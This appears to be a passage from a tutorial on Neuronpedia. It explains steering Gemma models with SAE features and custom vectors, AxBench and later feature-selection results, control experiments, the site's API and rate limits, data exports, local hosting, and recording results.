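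In other cases, the feature detects a concept without producing it, and the label may not show this. Feature 2878, from the same source as the example request, has three labels on Neuronpedia, including "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" and "numbers and separators". Someone steering with it couldn't tell from these labels whether to expect numbers or the words before them, so the logit effects are a better guide.

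### Custom vectors

Users can also steer with directions that don't come from an SAE. One common method uses contrastive pairs, texts that differ mainly in one respect, such as polite and rude versions of the same reply. Subtracting the average activation on one set from the average on the other gives a direction. A direction can also come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from activations.

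Signed-in users can paste a vector's values into the steering page or upload them with Neuronpedia's Python library. The documentation's example creates a vector called "dinosaurs" for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with a default strength of 44. It then uses the vector to steer the model as it writes a one-sentence story, and prints a link to the result. Each uploaded vector gets its own page, much as a feature does.

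Differences in length and hook can make an uploaded vector hard to compare with an SAE feature. A vector computed as the difference between two averages can have any length. Rescaling it to length 1 before uploading makes its strength comparable with that of a unit-length feature direction. The hook specifies where in the layer the vector is added. The dinosaur vector uses hook_resid_pre, the input to layer 20, while 20-gemmascope-res-16k uses hook_resid_post, the output of that layer. To steer at the same point as the SAE, a vector that uses hook_resid_pre needs to be assigned to layer 21.

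Probes also share a weakness with SAE encoders. A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, including quirks unrelated to how the model uses the concept, so it can be accurate and still steer badly. Jørgensen and Hansen cite this weakness as a reason to represent features with an SAE's decoder directions, not its encoder weights.

### AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in January 2025, tested how well SAE features steer Gemma 2 2B and 9B compared with simpler methods. It used Gemma Scope SAE features that already had labels on Neuronpedia.

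Each method had to work a given concept into the model's replies to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem. A language model then rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A zero for concept, instruction or fluency makes the whole score zero. Two of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples show how the scoring works. With an "Alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The response got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 1.5 overall. With a "China" feature, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response got full marks for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it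 scored 0 overall.

Steering with SAE features scored about 0.2 out of 2 on average, while prompting scored about 0.9. The prompts were instructions, written by GPT-4o mini, that told the model to include the concept. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, also did much better than SAE features.

Neuronpedia hosts directions from AxBench, and Lin describes them as searchable "concepts" and an alternative to SAE features. The method that produced them, ReFT-r1, learns a direction for each concept from examples. The page for one direction, about technical specifications of devices, lists its layer, hook and default strength of 52.5, so users can compare it with an SAE feature for a similar concept.

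### Choosing better features

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench undersold SAEs because it relied on poorly chosen and poorly labelled features. They replaced the automated labels with tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a question about baseball. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature fired, and predicted the tag if that share was above a threshold. They then scored how well each feature's predictions matched the real tags:

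F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w FP + FN)

TP counts correct predictions, FP counts false alarms and FN counts misses. The weight w adjusts for how common a tag is. With the chosen setting, a false alarm on a tag that appears on 1% of posts counts about ten times as much as a miss. This favours features that rarely fire outside their topic, even if they miss many examples of it.

They dropped rare tags and removed features with little effect on the model's output, using an output score proposed by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov in 2025. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum. They then clamped each feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at layers 17 and 32, and chose a strength for each one separately. To avoid inflating the results, they selected strengths on some replies and scored them on others.

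With tags from several of the forums, the SAE features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap on the concept rating alone had mostly closed. Steering with the features produced the concepts in their labels but made the rest of the reply somewhat worse. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

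The improvement probably came more from the choice of features than from the steering method. Steering with 100 randomly sampled features and their Neuronpedia labels gave results close to AxBench's. The features chosen by the selection method still steered better than random ones when paired with their Neuronpedia labels. The output score added only a modest improvement. Using very sparse SAEs also made little difference, although Wang, Hu and colleagues had found in 2025 that the link between interpretability and steering was strongest in sparse SAEs.

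AxBench measured how well SAE features steer towards a set of given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched very large SAEs for features that match common topics unusually well, so their result doesn't overturn AxBench's. Someone who needs one particular concept may not find a feature that matches it as well. Their method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it, so its success may depend on the model or its SAEs.

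The automated judge is another source of uncertainty. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave 0 to some replies that plainly contained the concept. With a "training" feature, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge detected no reference to training. A trial with Danish students showed no clear bias towards either method, but it was too small to rule one out.

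A feature found through Neuronpedia's label search is closer to AxBench's features than to the selected ones, so it makes sense to collect several candidates, discard those that fire on unrelated texts, and steer with each of the rest before choosing one.

### Controls for a sound test

One striking reply is weak evidence that steering worked, because the model might have written something similar without steering. Suppose a concept appears in five of ten steered replies and one of ten default replies. If steering had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise about 14% of the time. With seven against one, the figure falls to 2%. Ten seeds per condition are therefore enough to detect a large effect but not a moderate one. The temperature must be above 0, since at 0 every seed should give the same reply.

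The test should also cover several strengths, from one with no visible effect to one that makes the model's output incoherent. If the concept becomes more frequent over part of that range while the text stays fluent, the feature is a plausible cause. If the concept appears only as the text becomes incoherent, we learn little about the feature. The prompts used to judge a strength should differ from those used to choose it, as in Jørgensen and Hansen's study.

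Steering with a random direction shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all. The user can generate a random vector, rescale it to the length of the feature's direction and upload it as a custom vector at the same layer and hook. A few unrelated features from the same source are a stricter control, because the model may react more to directions it uses than to random ones. For "say number 8", features that promote other digits would be a good choice. If they raise the number of 8s just as much, the effect isn't specific to feature 14110.

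The last control is to give the unsteered model a plain instruction, such as "include the number 8 in your answer". Steering can show that a feature affects the output even if the instruction works better. But anyone who wants to use steering to control a model should expect the instruction to work better, and should compare how well the steered and instructed replies complete the user's task.

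## Working at scale and sharing results: the API, data exports and lists

A sound steering test can require too many replies to collect by hand in the browser. Comparing one feature with a random direction and three unrelated features, at five strengths and ten seeds each, takes 250 steered replies for a single prompt. A short script can collect them through Neuronpedia's API, a set of addresses to which a program can send requests. The API opened in March 2024 and now provides all of the site's functions.

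### Page, API, export or local copy

The web page is best for reading a few features closely. The API suits hundreds or a few thousand requests, especially if they involve new text, because processing new text requires running the model and Neuronpedia supplies the GPU.

A bulk export is the better choice for questions about every feature in a source, such as how many labels mention numbers, because they need only stored data. Fetching 16,384 features through the API at one per second would take four and a half hours and burden a free service. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* lists reducing server load as one reason for offering the files.

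A local copy of Neuronpedia makes sense for confidential text, for an SAE that isn't on the site, or for workloads far above the API's limits. The user then has to provide the hardware and maintain the software.

### The main API calls

Every feature page has a version in JSON, a text format that programs can read. To get it, insert /api/feature/ straight after the site's domain name, as Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains. Feature 6451 from the first section then has this path:

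/api/feature/gemma-2-2b/12-gemmascope-res-16k/6451

This is a GET request, the kind a browser sends when it opens a page, so anyone can try it in the address bar. Calls that run a model use POST requests, which send the text and settings as data.

| Task | What you send | What you get back | Name on a self-hosted inference server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a feature | Model, source and index | The stored data, including labels and activating texts | None, since no model runs |
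| Test a feature | A text and one feature or custom vector | Its activation values on the text | /activation/single |
| Find top features for a text | A text and a source set, or chosen sources from it | The features that fire most strongly | /activation/all |
| Find top features per token | A text and one source | The strongest features at each token | /activation/topk-by-token |
| Search explanations | A query and the collection to search | Features with labels close to the query in meaning | None |
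| Request an explanation | A feature, a method and an explainer model | A new label | None |
| Steer | A prompt, features or vectors, and settings | Default and steered text | /steer/completion or /steer/completion-chat |

The names in the last column come from the client library for Neuronpedia's inference server, the program that loads a model and runs text through it. The website uses different names. For example, its steering calls are /api/steer for plain text and /api/steer-chat for conversations. The site's interactive API reference lists each call's current name and fields and lets users test the call in the browser.

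In a steering request, the "layer" field takes the full source name, such as 20-gemmascope-res-16k, not just the number 20. Some calls ask for a source set instead, which is the source name without its layer number. For Llama 3.3 70B, the source is 50-resid-post-gf and the source set is resid-post-gf.

Reading a feature doesn't require an API key, and the documentation's steering example doesn't send one. Actions tied to an account, such as bookmarking a feature or uploading a vector, do require a key. Neuronpedia gives free keys to anyone who signs up, and its Python library reads the key from the environment variable NEURONPEDIA_API_KEY.

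Requesting an explanation can involve a second API key, for the company that runs the explainer model. When Lin added new OpenAI explainers in April 2025, users had to enable those models in their own OpenAI settings or the request would fail. The settings change could take over half an hour to come into effect.

The Python library saves the user from writing the requests by hand. Two lines fetch a feature:

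```python
from neuronpedia.np_sae_feature import SAEFeature
feature = SAEFeature.get("gemma-2-2b", "12-gemmascope-res-16k", "6451")
```

The index is in quotation marks because the library treats it as text, in case future indexes aren't numbers. The library can also upload a vector, steer with it and return a link to the saved chat, so a colleague can open a script's results in the browser.

### Testing a feature on 427 words

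In April 2025, Lin used the API to test whether a feature responds to words that start with "z". Such a feature is hard for SAEs to capture because of absorption, where a more specific feature, such as one for zebras, may fire instead of the general one.

The test used a Matryoshka SAE that David Chanin had trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. This kind of SAE is trained on several losses combined, each computed using only the first n features, with a different n for each loss. The first features therefore have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, which should favour general features. On a standard absorption test, this SAE had a mean score of 0.05, where 0 means no absorption.

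Lin first typed several z-words into TopK search by token and looked for a feature that fired on all of them, with the density threshold raised so that it wouldn't hide a general feature.

The search produced a candidate feature, but based on only a handful of words. Lin then ran each of 427 English Scrabble words starting with "z" through the activation test, and the feature fired on all of them.

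The result is good evidence against absorption for this feature, since absorption would have shown up as misses. But it doesn't show whether the feature also fires on other words, because a feature that fired on every English word would also have scored 427 out of 427.

False alarms matter a lot here because z-words are rare. Suppose one word in 1,000 starts with "z", and the feature fires on all of these and on 1% of other words. In 100,000 words, it would fire on 100 z-words and 999 others, so only about one activation in eleven would match the label.

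The natural control is a long list of words with other initials. If the feature fired on none of 427 such words, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.7% (at 95% confidence), and most of its activations could be on words with other initials. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such words with no false alarms.

Checking activation density is quicker. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens and only 0.1% of tokens belong to z-words, at least nine in ten of its activations are on other tokens, and the activating texts should show what those tokens are.

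The Scrabble list also omits proper names, such as Zurich and Zoe, and testing words one at a time doesn't show how the feature behaves in a sentence. Many Scrabble words are rare, and models often split rare words into pieces. If dozens of them begin with the same piece, such as "zy", the list provides far fewer than 427 independent tests. The inference server's /tokenize call shows how each word is split.

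A good control list would include "pizza" and "lazy", which have a "z" elsewhere, and "xylophone", which starts with the same sound. The script should read activations only from the word's own tokens, not from the marker at the start of the text. It should also save the activation values instead of a yes or no, since a feature that reaches 40 on "zebra" and 0.2 on "zinc" barely detects "zinc".

### Limits and ways round them

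Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests per hour, so the 250-reply test at the start of this section takes slightly over an hour, and repeating it with ten prompts takes more than ten hours. Each response includes the default, unsteered reply, so the baseline needs no extra requests.

A script should save each response as it arrives, so that an error late in the run doesn't waste the earlier requests, and pause when it reaches the limit. It also helps to try a few strengths by hand first and drop those that have no effect or produce gibberish.

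Batching reduces the number of requests for activation tests. When Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, one request could carry up to four prompts of 256 tokens each. At that rate, the z-word test would need 107 requests instead of 427. The token limit rules out batching for features that fire only after a long context.

Faster software has since eased the pressure on the service. On August 31, 2026, Lin released interp-engine, which runs Neuronpedia's steering, activation tests, circuit tracing and newer lenses. It extends vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly, to read and change activations at 34 standard points in a model.

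Lin reports that interp-engine has over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common choice for research, when running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration with the Jacobian lens on the same model, interp-engine finished about seven times faster and gave the same output. Throughput normally counts work across many simultaneous requests, so one person running one prompt would probably see a speedup closer to seven times.

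Lin says the extra speed lets Neuronpedia raise its rate limits, host larger models and accept longer texts. The documentation's rate limits page is therefore worth checking before planning a large run. Researchers with their own hardware can run interp-engine directly, with no hourly cap. A companion tool, GPU Sizer, recommends a graphics processor for a given model and set of measurement points.

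A higher limit doesn't help with sources that have no live inference. The Available Resources page lists the models and sources that can run on new text.

### What the exports contain

The data exports contain the activations, explanations and metadata behind the feature pages. When Lin published them in March 2025, they covered all of Neuronpedia's public data, including over 3 billion activations and more than 60 million features and similar units. The site's collection now exceeds five terabytes, so most people should download only the sources they need.

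Three billion activations across 60 million features average about 50 per feature, but feature 6451 fired on roughly 2,100 tokens in its sample. An export is therefore good for comparing labels or finding features with similar activating texts, but it can't show every place where a feature fired or how the feature responds to a new sentence.

Analyzing new text requires the model and the SAE's weights, which the exports don't include. The configuration box on a feature page names the SAE's repository and has a "How To Load" link. The exports also leave out personal details such as email and IP addresses.

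If a source's file is missing, users can email the team, who can usually provide it within 48 hours, according to *API and Exports*.

### Running a local copy

The code is free to use and change under the MIT licence. Neuronpedia's instructions recommend at least 16 gigabytes of memory and assume macOS, so other systems may need small changes. Two commands start the website on the user's own machine:

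```
make webapp-localhost-build
make webapp-localhost-run
```

The database is empty at first. To fill it, the user opens the admin panel, expands a source set such as res-jb under gpt2-small, and clicks Download next to one source, such as 10-res-jb. Importing that source can take up to an hour, and the instructions advise starting with one.

The admin panel can't resume an interrupted import, and it doesn't check whether a finished one is complete. A partial import is easy to miss because the imported pages look normal. Users can check for one by comparing the number of features in the local database with the number in the configuration box on the public site. If the numbers differ, clicking Re-sync downloads the whole source again.

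Explanation search needs an OpenAI key even on a local copy. It sends each query to an OpenAI model that turns text into a list of 256 numbers representing its meaning, then looks for labels with similar numbers. Without a key, the search returns nothing, which a user could mistake for a lack of matching features.

Steering and live tests need a local inference server too. The user builds it, starts it with a model and source set, and waits for the message "Initialized: True". The local setup supports only one server at a time, so to compare two models, the user has to stop the server and restart it with the other model.

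Researchers can also add their own SAEs by uploading them to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and registering them in SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs. The program SAEDashboard then runs sample texts through the model and builds the feature pages, which takes half an hour to a few hours. A script then converts the files for Neuronpedia.

The sample settings matter when comparing the new SAE with an existing one. The example in the instructions uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, a third fewer than in the sample for feature 6451, so rare features will have fewer activating texts. The researcher can keep the finished pages private or send the files to the Neuronpedia team, which adds them to the public datasets.

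### Sharing features and results

Each feature page has its own link, and chat programs such as Slack show a preview image when someone posts the link. Stars are personal bookmarks, and users can also collect features in a list with a description. A list of candidates for "starts with z", for example, is more useful if the description explains how the researcher searched and the list includes the features that failed. Every feature page also has a comment section, which is a good place to report a counterexample to the feature's label.

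Writers can embed a feature in a blog post or online paper by copying the embed code from its page. Separate switches show or hide the explanation, plots, activations, test box, steering button and link. Hiding the explanation lets readers form their own view of the activating texts before they see the label. An embedded page can change after publication if somebody relabels the feature, so the article should also include the original label as text.

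Searches and steered chats also have links. TopK search by token updates the page's address as the user changes the search, and a steering response from the API can include a link in its "shareUrl" field.

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) says the site stores searches and steering results, and that only people with the link can open them. A prompt is stored on Neuronpedia's servers even if the link is never shared, so a private local copy of the site is better for confidential text.

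Contributions are more public, since Neuronpedia may credit votes and explanations to usernames and researchers may receive the explanations in data exports. Users can change their username at any time, or ask for deletion by writing from the email address on their account. Deleting an explanation from the site presumably won't remove it from files others have already downloaded.

### Recording a result

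A record of a feature needs its exact model, source and index. "Gemma 2 2B", for instance, could mean the base model, gemma-2-2b, or the chat version, gemma-2-2b-it. If a result relies on a label, the record should also include the label's wording, the explanation method, the explainer model and any score.

Neuronpedia doesn't save activation tests, so a record of one needs to include the full input text, whether that text included the opening marker, and the activation value at each token. A record of a search should include the sources searched, the density threshold and the sort order.

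Steering experiments have more details to record: the prompt, method, each feature's strength, multiplier, temperature, seed, presence penalty and token limit, and whether steering applied to special tokens. Saving the complete request and response as JSON captures most of this.

A paper that uses Neuronpedia data should give the date the researcher collected it, because both labels and software change. Neuronpedia's suggested citation gives the year as 2023, when the site began. While checking interp-engine against other programs on more than 50 models, Lin's team found and helped fix errors in some of those programs, so an old activation value may not match a new one for the same text.
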